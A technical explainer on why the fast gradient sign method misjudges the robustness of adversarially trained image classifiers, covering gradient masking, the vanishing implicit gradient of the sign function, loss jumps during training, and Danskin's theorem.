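# Why the fast gradient sign method is an unreliable guide to the robustness of adversarially trained models

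## What are the fast gradient sign method, adversarial training and gradient masking?

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks identical to a person. The copy is an adversarial example, meaning an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes adversarial examples with very little computation. Adversarial training means making these examples throughout training and teaching the model to label them correctly. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer lead attacks to the adversarial examples that still exist. The model can then pass any test that depends on its gradients, including FGSM.

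The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the earliest known attacks of this kind to 1988, and notes that in 2004 researchers showed that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers used in spam filters. It credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, how to construct them for neural networks by gradient optimisation. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) shows the best-known case, in which a small calculated change to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it as a gibbon with high confidence.

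### The budget and the input gradient

A perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), usually defines how slight the change must be. It is the most that any one input coordinate, such as a pixel value, may change. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that every pixel may change by up to ε, with no limit on how many pixels change. In symbols, a perturbation δ is within budget if $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among the coordinates of δ.

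The choice of ε depends on the data. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, experimenters use 0.25 or 0.3 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after changes this large. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common value is 8 on a scale of 255, or about 0.03. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) remarks that with ε above 0.5 an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, which would make the test pointless.

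The attacker also needs a direction in which to change the input. A classifier has parameters θ, and a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly it does on input x when the correct label is y. Ordinary training differentiates the loss with respect to θ and adjusts θ to reduce the loss. The attacker instead keeps θ fixed and differentiates with respect to x. The resulting gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for finding gradients in a network, computes it in one pass.

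### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by treating the loss as if it were a straight line (in many dimensions, a flat plane) around the input. Write g for the input gradient. Then for a small perturbation

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g_1\delta_1 + g_2\delta_2 + \dots + g_n\delta_n .$$

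The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. The limit on one coordinate has no bearing on any other, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The term $g_i\delta_i$ can reach at most $\varepsilon|g_i|$, and it does so when δᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. Doing this for every coordinate gives

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

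with a predicted rise in the loss of ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. The sizes of the gradient's entries have dropped out of the perturbation, and a pixel with a tiny slope moves exactly as far as a pixel with a steep one.

A small example shows why this is the worst case for a linear model. Suppose a model computes a score from four inputs with weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4), the attacker wants to raise the score, and ε is 0.1. The signed step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which adds 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.12 to the score. A step proportional to the weights, scaled so that no input changes by more than ε, is (0.1, −0.04, 0.02, −0.08). It adds only 0.092 because it changes three of the inputs by less than ε allows.

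With the same ε and the same average weight size of 0.3, the score rises by ε × 0.3 × n, where n is the number of inputs. That is about 23.5 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and about 92 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, though no value changes by more than 0.1. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel. With 784 weights of size 0.3, changes of 0.1 with random signs typically move the score by about 0.84. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples in general arise this way, as many changes too small to see, all aligned with the weights, add up to a large change in the output.

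For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the true maximum of the loss within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. For a deep network, the linear estimate of the loss is only an approximation, but they argued that common network designs behave linearly enough for FGSM to work, and their results supported this for the networks of the time. At the same ε, a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

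FGSM approximates the loss using its gradient at x, but then moves every coordinate by ε in a single step. If the loss curves between x and the new point, the gradient at x is a poor guide to the loss there.

### Adversarial training as a contest

If FGSM makes adversarial examples almost for free, a developer can afford to train on them. Mądry and colleagues gave the now-standard statement of what such training is trying to do:

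$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation, inside the brackets, searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation looks for parameters that keep even this worst loss low on average over the data. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) had already set out a very similar formula from Huang and colleagues. The formulation is appealing because a small maximum at an input means that no perturbation within the budget does much harm there, whatever method the attacker uses.

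That guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network, so developers substitute an attack. With FGSM, each training step takes a batch of examples, computes the input gradient under the current parameters, moves every input coordinate by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, computes the loss on the altered inputs with their original labels, and updates θ to lower that loss. The next step computes new perturbations using the updated parameters. Each update treats the perturbation as constant, because the sign function's derivative is zero or undefined.

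FGSM thus approximates the inner maximisation in one step, and the quality of the approximation depends on the budget ε. Mądry and colleagues observe that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds examples near those a more thorough search would find. NIST lists adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient. It also notes that adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, and that stronger training attacks produce more resilient models.

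### Stronger attacks and robust accuracy

The usual stronger attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Where FGSM takes one large step, PGD takes many small ones of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which here moves any coordinate more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random point within the budget and, on MNIST, used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. This multi-step attack therefore needs 40 gradient computations per image, while FGSM, a single-step attack, needs one. People train with FGSM because it takes so much less computation.

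Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The results are good evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum loss for the networks they examined, though all the runs could have missed an isolated peak.

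Attacks also differ in whose gradient they use. A white-box attack computes gradients on the target model itself. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on another model and then applies it to the target, which works because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that a transfer attack can work when the attacker sees only the target's labels. They sent images to a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind and trained a substitute network on the labels it returned. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made on the substitute.

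Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specific attack and budget, so a reported figure is incomplete without the name of the attack. The table gives results from Mądry and colleagues for one CIFAR-10 network, which they trained with seven-step PGD and a budget of 8 out of 255.

| Attack | Model that supplied the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
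| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
| FGSM | A separately trained copy | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | A copy trained only on unaltered images | 85.6% |

The same network scores between 45.8% and 85.6%, depending on the attacker and the method. The lowest figure is the most informative, but it is still an upper limit because a better attack could lower it. Multi-step attacks do more damage than single-step ones, and attacks that use the network's own gradient do more damage than those that use another network's, as one would expect if the network's gradients are useful to an attacker.

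### The 2014 experiment

Goodfellow and colleagues had tried adversarial training with FGSM three years earlier, and much of their interest lay in whether it would improve accuracy on ordinary test images. They trained on an equal mixture of the loss on each clean example and the loss on its FGSM version:

$$\tilde{L} = 0.5\,L(\theta, x, y) + 0.5\,L\big(\theta,\, x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\, y\big).$$

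The weight of 0.5 was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not look for a better one. With that weight, a maxout network with 1,600 units per layer averaged 0.782% error on clean MNIST images, matching the best result then reported for that version of the task.

The gain against attack looked much larger. Adversarial training cut this kind of network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training with random noise didn't work as well as training on the signed gradient step. A network trained with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel still had an error of 86.2% on FGSM examples, and one trained with uniform random noise had an error of 90.4%.

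They also tested each model on adversarial examples computed on the other. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network gave the undefended one an error of 40.9%. Perturbations computed on the undefended network gave the adversarially trained one an error of 19.6%, slightly more than the 17.9% from perturbations computed on its own gradient.

This is the opposite of what one would expect, because a white-box attacker knows everything about the target. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the target's own gradient does more damage, but here a step computed on a different network did slightly more. The gap is about 170 images in a test set of 10,000, which is too large to attribute to chance but easy to overlook beside a fall of more than seventy points. Goodfellow and colleagues took the exchange as a sign that the trained model was the more robust of the two, and on these figures it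 was. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, later cited the same result as an early hint that adversarially trained models might remain vulnerable to transfer attacks.

### Gradient masking

Such a gap can indicate gradient masking, a term Papernot and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper as the attack on MetaMind. They were testing defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first one to smooth its responses. When they computed FGSM directly on a distilled network, the defence held. When they computed FGSM on an undistilled substitute and carried the examples over, the attack succeeded at every setting of the defence they tried. The target and the attack formula were the same in both cases, so the distilled network must have had adversarial examples within reach that its own gradient did not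 lead to. Papernot and colleagues also classed adversarial training against very small perturbations as gradient masking.

The first evaluations of defensive distillation reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then tested the defense with their own white-box attacks, which used a better objective, and found adversarial examples for every image they tried.

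OpenAI illustrates gradient masking with a thought experiment in which a classifier that outputs probabilities, such as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat, is changed to output only the most likely label. A tiny change to the image now doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to alter the image. But the classifier still mislabels every image it mislabelled before. An attacker can train a similar model that outputs probabilities, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original.

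A flat output is only one way for a gradient to become useless. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts gradients as masked if they are too small, too noisy or point in the wrong direction, whether or not the defender intended it. Under the definition in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a defence masks its gradients when following the gradient at the input does not lead an attacker towards the closest adversarial examples. This wider definition is the right one for FGSM because the attack uses only the gradient's signs. Shrinking the gradient a thousandfold leaves the FGSM perturbation unchanged, so the attack is weakened only if the gradient is exactly zero or has the wrong signs.

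Computed gradients are sometimes exactly zero by accident. The networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which classify marks on ballots, often produced outputs so close to 1 and 0 that they rounded to exactly those values, and for two of the designs the computed gradient then became zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, an FGSM step leaves the input unchanged in these cases.

A gradient with the wrong sign is harder to notice. Suppose two models each take a single pixel as input, the budget is 0.1, and both have a loss close to zero at the original value x. The first model's loss stays close to zero from x − 0.1 to x + 0.1, so it has no adversarial example within the budget. The second model's loss climbs steeply towards x + 0.1, where the model gives the wrong answer, but a tiny dip in the curve around x makes the loss slope the other way there. FGSM follows the slope at x and moves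 to x − 0.1, where the loss is still low. It therefore finds no adversarial example for either model, though only the first is robust.

A defence's design can cause gradient masking, whether or not the designer intends it, for example by including a component that has no derivative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reserves the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily masks the gradient, and distinguishes them from models that learn during training to make their gradients point the wrong way. Any masking that adversarial training produces is of the learned kind, and appears because it lowered the training loss.

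### One attack, two jobs

FGSM can be used to generate training examples or to test the finished model, and its weakness has different consequences in each case.

FGSM can prove that a model has an adversarial example, but a failed attack shows only that one point within the budget is harmless and gives very little information about the rest. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM "was designed to be fast, rather than optimal", and that a bound from attacks that often fail may be useless. Still, testing a model with FGSM doesn't change the model. The CIFAR-10 network in the table looks about ten points more robust under FGSM than under 20-step PGD, but it does have a fair amount of robustness, which anyone can measure by running PGD.

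When FGSM is used in training, it affects the model's parameters. If it stops finding damaging perturbations partway through, the model trains on easy examples from then on, and testing it with a different attack afterwards won't fix it. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM with a large perturbation budget had no robustness to PGD. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* had already warned that adversarial training does not adapt to attacks it has not seen, and advised training on examples from every known attack. This is sound advice, but following it gives up most of the speed that made FGSM attractive.

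The two weaknesses compound when one attack serves for both training and evaluation, as in 2014. Training reduces the loss on FGSM examples over thousands of updates, and the evaluator then reports the error on FGSM examples. That error falls whether the model has become robust or FGSM has become bad at attacking it.

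## Why does the sign function hide the adversary's response from gradient descent?

A training step that changes a model's parameters also changes the FGSM perturbation, because the attack computes the perturbation from the model's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that gradient descent on FGSM examples does not account for this response by the adversary, because the derivative of the sign function is "zero or undefined everywhere". They gave no derivation, but it is short and also leads to a formula for what gradient descent leaves out.

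### Two ways for the loss to change

Write δ(θ) for the perturbation that an attack produces against a model with parameters θ. The training loss on the resulting adversarial example is $F(\theta) = L(\theta, x + \delta(\theta), y)$. The parameters enter F twice, since they determine both how the model classifies a given input and which input the attack produces. The chain rule gives each effect its own term:

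$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The first (direct) term is the rate at which the loss changes with the parameters if the perturbation stays fixed. The second term accounts for the adversary's response. It multiplies dδ/dθ, the rate at which the perturbation changes with the parameters, by the rate at which the loss changes with the perturbation, measured at the adversarial example. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call dδ/dθ the implicit gradient in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*.

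For many attacks the implicit gradient is not zero. If an attacker adds a multiple of the gradient itself, so that δ = c·g, a small change in the parameters slightly changes g and therefore δ. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that training can take the adversary's reaction into account in that case.

### The implicit gradient of FGSM

FGSM sets $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i(\theta))$, where gᵢ is the i-th entry of the input gradient at x. For any single parameter θₖ, the chain rule gives

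$$\frac{\partial \delta_i}{\partial \theta_k} = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}'(g_i) \cdot \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial \theta_k}.$$

The last factor measures how the parameter affects the input gradient, and it is usually not zero. The middle factor, the derivative of the sign function, makes the product zero anyway. The sign function equals −1 for every negative number and +1 for every positive one, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where the function jumps and has no derivative.

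The same result follows without the chain rule. Suppose gᵢ is 0.003. A small enough change in θ leaves gᵢ positive, so δᵢ stays at +ε and its derivative with respect to θ is zero. This holds for every nonzero coordinate of g, however small. If no coordinate of g is zero, the implicit gradient is zero and the direct term equals the derivative of F.

The remaining coordinates are those where gᵢ = 0. If gᵢ passes through zero as θ varies, δᵢ jumps between −ε and +ε and has no derivative at the crossing. If gᵢ stays at zero over a range of θ, as it does for a pixel that doesn't affect the network's output, δᵢ also stays at zero and its derivative is again zero.

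The argument relies on gᵢ varying continuously with θ. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. When a parameter change switches one of these units on or off, the input gradient can jump, so a sign may flip without gᵢ passing through zero. The implicit gradient is still zero on both sides of the switch.

*ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) gives the same total derivative for FGSM training, but writes the derivative of the sign function as a Dirac delta, an idealised spike that is infinite at the origin and zero everywhere else. (The exact derivative is twice a delta, because the sign function rises by 2.) The two versions agree wherever gᵢ is not zero, but the delta also represents the size of the perturbation's jump when gᵢ crosses zero, which an ordinary derivative cannot do.

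### What training software computes

Libraries such as PyTorch apply the chain rule automatically and use zero as the derivative of the sign function. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Torch.sign breaks autograd dynamic graph* explained that the function's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so no gradient can be expected to pass through it.

A developer can therefore implement FGSM training either by marking the adversarial example as a constant before computing the loss or by letting the software differentiate through the attack. The second option requires extra computation, but the term it adds to the gradient is zero, so both give the same parameter update. An experiment comparing the two would not show whether anticipating the attack helps a model.

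The CleverHans library of attacks and defences illustrates both styles. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes a training function that accepts the attack's output as a symbolic expression, averages the losses on clean and adversarial inputs, and leaves the rest of the training algorithm unchanged. The library also has a multi-step attack with momentum that ends every step with an explicit instruction to treat the result as a constant. When the budget limits each coordinate separately, this attack takes signed steps, and the instruction makes no numerical difference. If the budget instead limits the overall length of the perturbation, the attack rescales the gradient without taking its sign, and the instruction removes a response term that is generally not zero.

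### Jumps in the training loss

The adversary's response can be large even though its derivative is zero, because it happens all at once. As long as the signs of g stay the same, FGSM adds the same perturbation, and F varies as smoothly with θ as the network's ordinary loss does. When one sign flips, the attack moves to a different corner of the box of permitted inputs, and F switches to the loss at that corner. F is therefore made of smooth pieces, one for each pattern of signs that occurs, and its value can jump at the boundaries between them.

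The size of the gap follows from a quadratic approximation to the loss around x. Let H be the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope along coordinate i changes as coordinate j moves. Then

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j .$$

Suppose that gᵢ rises through zero, so that δᵢ flips from −ε to +ε while every other coordinate stays put. Only three parts of the expression contain δᵢ:

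- The linear part, $g_i\delta_i$, changes by $2\varepsilon g_i$, which is zero because gᵢ is zero at the crossing.
- The part with δᵢ squared, $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}\delta_i^2$, equals $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}\varepsilon^2$ both before and after.
- The cross terms add up to $\delta_i\sum_{j\neq i}H_{ij}\delta_j$, because each pair of coordinates appears twice in the double sum and the factor of one half cancels the repetition. Here δᵢ rises by 2ε.

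The jump is therefore

$$\Delta F = 2\varepsilon \sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij}\,\delta_j .$$

The sum is the slope along coordinate i after all the other coordinates have moved. FGSM chooses the sign of δᵢ from the slope at x, which is zero at the crossing, but the effect of that choice on the loss depends on the slope near the corner. If the sum is positive, +ε gives a higher loss than −ε on both sides of the crossing. FGSM correctly chooses +ε when gᵢ is slightly positive, but wrongly chooses −ε when gᵢ is slightly negative.

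A case with two input coordinates and one parameter shows the consequences. Take ε = 0.1 and the loss

$$L(\theta, x+\delta) = 0.5 + \theta\delta_1 + \delta_2 + 4\,\delta_1\delta_2 .$$

The input gradient at x is (θ, 1), and H₁₂ is 4. FGSM always sets δ₂ to +0.1 and sets δ₁ to +0.1 or −0.1, matching the sign of θ. The formula gives a jump of 2 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.08 at θ = 0. The table compares the two sides of this jump.

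| θ | FGSM perturbation | Loss on the FGSM example | Slope with respect to θ | Highest loss within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.641 | 0.1 | 0.641 |
| −0.01 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.561 | −0.1 | 0.639 |

Gradient descent starts at θ = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.2. The slope is 0.1, so θ moves by −0.02, to −0.01. Based on the slope, this step should lower the loss by 0.002, but the loss on the FGSM example falls by 0.08. The highest loss within the budget, which measures actual robustness, falls by only 0.002. Almost all of the apparent improvement comes from the attack moving the first coordinate the wrong way.

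On the next step the slope is −0.1, so gradient descent moves θ back to 0.01. The slope again predicts a fall of 0.002, but the loss rises by 0.08. With this learning rate, θ alternates between the two values forever. Neither slope contains any information about the jump, so gradient descent can't predict the rise, and it produced the earlier fall only by chance.

The change in F over a training step is the accumulated effect of the slopes within the pieces plus the sum of the jumps that the step crosses. Gradient descent uses only the slopes. If the network's loss is continuous, the highest loss within the budget has no jumps, because the set of permitted perturbations stays the same while the loss at each of them changes gradually. Every jump in F therefore reflects a change in how close the attack comes to that highest loss.

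Each δⱼ is +ε or −ε, so the jump is proportional to ε², and halving ε divides it by four if the curvature stays the same. This fits the observation by Mądry and colleagues that FGSM approximates a fuller search well when ε is small. The jump also depends on whether the terms in the sum have the same sign. Suppose that ε is 8/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and every relevant entry of H has size 0.01. One flip then changes the loss by about 0.06 if all 3,071 terms have the same sign, but typically by about 0.001 if their signs are random.

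Training averages the loss over a batch, which reduces the effect of each sign flip, but a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images involves 393,216 signs, and one update can flip many of them. When some flips raise the loss and others lower it, the jumps partly cancel and resemble noise. The average loss falls sharply only when many flips weaken the attack together.

The formula is exact only if the loss is quadratic throughout the box. Otherwise, the jump is still the difference in loss between the two corners, with the other coordinates held at their FGSM values. In a ReLU network, the slopes change mostly at the kinks where units switch on and off, so second derivatives at a single point can badly underestimate the jump.

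Golgooni and colleagues looked for such changes during real training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a single signed step from a random starting point. They then compared the perturbations for the same batch in consecutive epochs (full passes through the training data). The difference between the perturbations jumped in the epoch when accuracy under PGD collapsed. In a second run, they left out the 35% of gradient entries closest to zero when making the perturbation, and the jump did not occur.

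This would be expected if many of the flips occur at coordinates with tiny slopes. It doesn't establish that the flips caused the collapse, because the network's weights also changed abruptly in that epoch, which would have altered the perturbations anyway.

Second derivatives with respect to the parameters also fail to detect the jumps. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) follows the standard practice of holding adversarial examples fixed when measuring the curvature of the training loss, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. For FGSM, differentiating through the attack would give the same result as holding the examples fixed anywhere inside a smooth piece of the loss, and it would also miss the jumps at the edges.

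### Why a linear model has no jumps

In logistic regression the missing response costs nothing. The model computes a score w·x + b, the label y is +1 or −1, and the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)})$. The input gradient is a negative multiple of y·w, so FGSM sets δᵢ to −εy sign(wᵢ). Each coordinate then lowers the score for the correct label by ε|wᵢ|, and together they lower it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The loss on the adversarial example is

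$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-y(w\cdot x+b) + \varepsilon\|w\|_1}\right).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this kind of formula in 2014, but their printed version also multiplies the norm term by the label, which gives the term the wrong sign when y is −1. Feng and Paudice give a form that is correct for both labels.

A sign can flip here only when a weight passes through zero. At zero, the pixel has no influence on the score, so it makes no difference whether the attack raises or lowers that pixel. In the four-input example of the previous section, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is 0.12. If the third weight falls from 0.1 to −0.1, this quantity falls continuously to 0.11 and then rises back to 0.12, with an abrupt change in slope where the weight is zero.

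The jump formula gives the same result. The logistic loss curves as the input changes, but its Hessian entry $H_{ij}$ is a positive number times $w_iw_j$, so every term in the sum is zero when $w_i$ is zero. In a deep network, however, a pixel can have zero slope at $x$ and still affect the loss strongly once other pixels have changed.

Treating the perturbation as a constant also gives the right gradient in the linear case. With δ fixed, the derivative of −y(w·(x+δ)+b) with respect to wᵢ is −yxᵢ − yδᵢ = −yxᵢ + ε sign(wᵢ). Differentiating the exponent in the formula above gives the same expression. The ε sign(wᵢ) term pushes every weight towards zero at the same rate, so a weight grows only if its pixel is associated with the label strongly enough to outweigh the adversary's ε. Training therefore adapts to the attack even though the implicit gradient is zero.

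This pressure resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the training loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in adversarial training the norm acts on the score, inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example with a wide enough margin, while the effect of ordinary weight decay persists. If the model fits the data poorly, the adversarial pressure does not fade, and it makes the fit worse.

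For a linear model, FGSM finds the perturbation that maximizes the loss, so training cannot lower the loss by causing the attack to miss that perturbation. Feng and Paudice proved that if some linear classifier separates the two classes under every permitted perturbation, gradient descent with any constant step size makes the weights converge in direction to the classifier with the largest margin against the worst perturbation.

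Progress can still be very slow. Feng and Paudice showed that for any budget and any number of training steps, there is a dataset on which the loss stays above its minimum by at least an amount that depends only on the budget. Removing the jumps removes the false improvements of the two-coordinate example, but it doesn't make adversarial training as easy as ordinary training.

### Fast adversarial training as a two-level problem

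Zhang and colleagues used the implicit gradient to work out which problem single-step training solves. They start from bilevel optimisation, in which an upper problem depends on the solution of a lower one. Here the upper problem is to choose θ to minimise the training loss, and the lower problem is to choose δ within the budget to minimise an attack objective. If the attack objective is the negative of the training loss, this is the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues posed. Because θ is chosen first, choosing it well requires allowing for the adversary's response, δ. The implicit gradient carries information about that response.

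The method they analysed is fast adversarial training, which Wong and colleagues published in 2020. It starts from a random perturbation z, takes one signed step of size α (typically 1.25ε), and projects the result back into the budget. Zhang and colleagues showed that this step exactly solves a simplified lower problem:

$$\delta^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\delta}\; (\delta - z)^\top \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, z)\big) + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\delta - z\|_2^2 ,$$

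where δ has to stay within the budget and ℓ_atk is the attack objective. The first part is a linear stand-in for that objective, with the signs of the gradient in place of the gradient itself. The second penalises distance from the starting point.

The attacker can solve for each coordinate separately. If $s$ is the sign of the attack objective's gradient in a coordinate and $d$ is the change in that coordinate, the attacker minimises $sd + d^2/(2\alpha)$, which gives $d = -\alpha s$. Because the attack objective is the negative of the training loss, this moves the coordinate by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the training loss. Projection then keeps the perturbation within the budget.

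To train the model, one would substitute this solution into the upper problem and take the total derivative with respect to θ. Zhang and colleagues set the implicit gradient to zero because the starting point z does not depend on θ and the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. Only the direct term remains, which gives the ordinary update of fast adversarial training. On this reading, the method solves a linearised two-level problem rather than the min-max problem, and its update ignores how the attacker would respond to a change in θ.

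Zhang and colleagues present the zero derivative as an approximation that requires treating both the sign and the projection as differentiable. But wherever small changes in θ leave every sign unchanged, the derivative is zero without that assumption, because the projection's input and output do not change either. The approximation fails only where a sign flips.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that it is unclear whether the update reduces the upper objective enough, and that strong guarantees are unlikely while the lower problem contains a discrete sign. The two-coordinate example supports this conclusion, because training fails to settle even though the derivative is correct at every point the parameter visits. Their method, Fast-BAT, keeps the gradient's actual values in the lower problem, so the implicit gradient no longer vanishes.

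One could also try to measure the adversary's response without differentiating the attack. In *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026) consider settings where the training algorithm can observe the lower-level problem's solution but not how the solver found it. They change one parameter at a time, observe how far the solution moves, and divide by the size of the change.

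With FGSM, this estimate has no stable value near a flip. In the two-coordinate example, δ₁ changes by 0.2 as θ goes from −0.01 to 0.01, which gives an estimate of 10. Over an interval a tenth as wide around the flip, the estimate is 100. Away from the flip, the estimate is zero. The approach also requires a new attack for each parameter, and networks commonly have millions of parameters.

FGSM training alternates between attacking a model with fixed parameters and updating the parameters on fixed examples, and each attack takes a single large step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that this combination can make the inner maximisation collapse, after which the whole procedure becomes ineffective.

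Alternation cannot be a sufficient cause, because training with PGD alternates in the same way, and Mądry and colleagues obtained substantial robustness with it. PGD with signed steps also has the same zero implicit gradient. Its starting point does not depend on θ, and if a small parameter change leaves the current point and all the signs unchanged, it leaves the next point unchanged too. The difference lies in how close each attack comes to the true maximum. At that maximum, under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, the direct term is sufficient for gradient descent.

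## When does it matter that the model cannot anticipate the attack?

Like FGSM training, PGD training leaves out the adversary's response, but it works far better. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, while a network of the same design trained with FGSM had 0.0%.

Ignoring how the attack responds to a change in the model's parameters matters little when the attack has found the most damaging perturbation, because the response then has no first-order effect on the loss. As the parameter change gets smaller, the error from ignoring the response shrinks faster than the change does.

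### Danskin's theorem

Write φ(θ) for the highest loss within the budget at one input:

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where S is the set of permitted perturbations. A theorem that J. M. Danskin published in 1966 gives the slope of φ under three conditions:

- S is nonempty and compact, which here means closed and bounded. The box of perturbations within ε qualifies.
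- For every fixed δ in S, the loss is differentiable with respect to θ.
- The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is continuous in θ and δ together.

Let S*(θ) be the set of perturbations that reach the maximum, and let φ′(θ; h) be the rate at which φ changes as the parameters start to move in direction h. Then

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

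If there is only one maximiser, δ*, then φ is differentiable at θ and

$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

The right-hand side is just the direct term. The theorem doesn't require the loss to be convex in the parameters, which makes it attractive for neural networks.

A short argument shows why it holds when the maximiser is unique. Suppose the parameters move from θ to θ′, and the worst perturbation moves from δ* to δ′. The adversary could still use δ* at θ′, so φ rises by at least as much as the loss at δ* does. Before the move, δ′ gave a loss no higher than φ(θ), so φ rises by at most as much as the loss at δ′ does. As θ′ approaches θ, δ′ approaches δ*, so the two bounds have the same slope in the limit.

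The same result follows from the response term in the chain rule, which multiplies the movement of each perturbation coordinate by the slope of the loss along it. At a maximum, this product is zero for every coordinate. The slope is zero along any coordinate strictly inside its permitted range. It may be nonzero along a coordinate at the edge of its range, but then a small parameter change does not move that coordinate.

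An attack that stops at a point that is not a maximum evaluates the direct term at the wrong input, and a further move by the adversary could change the loss at first order. Both errors are small if the loss is smooth and the attack misses a maximum only slightly. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for approximate maximisers, which are all that a computer can usually find. But FGSM can miss by 2ε in a single coordinate, the full width of the box, and its perturbation may not be even approximately the worst one.

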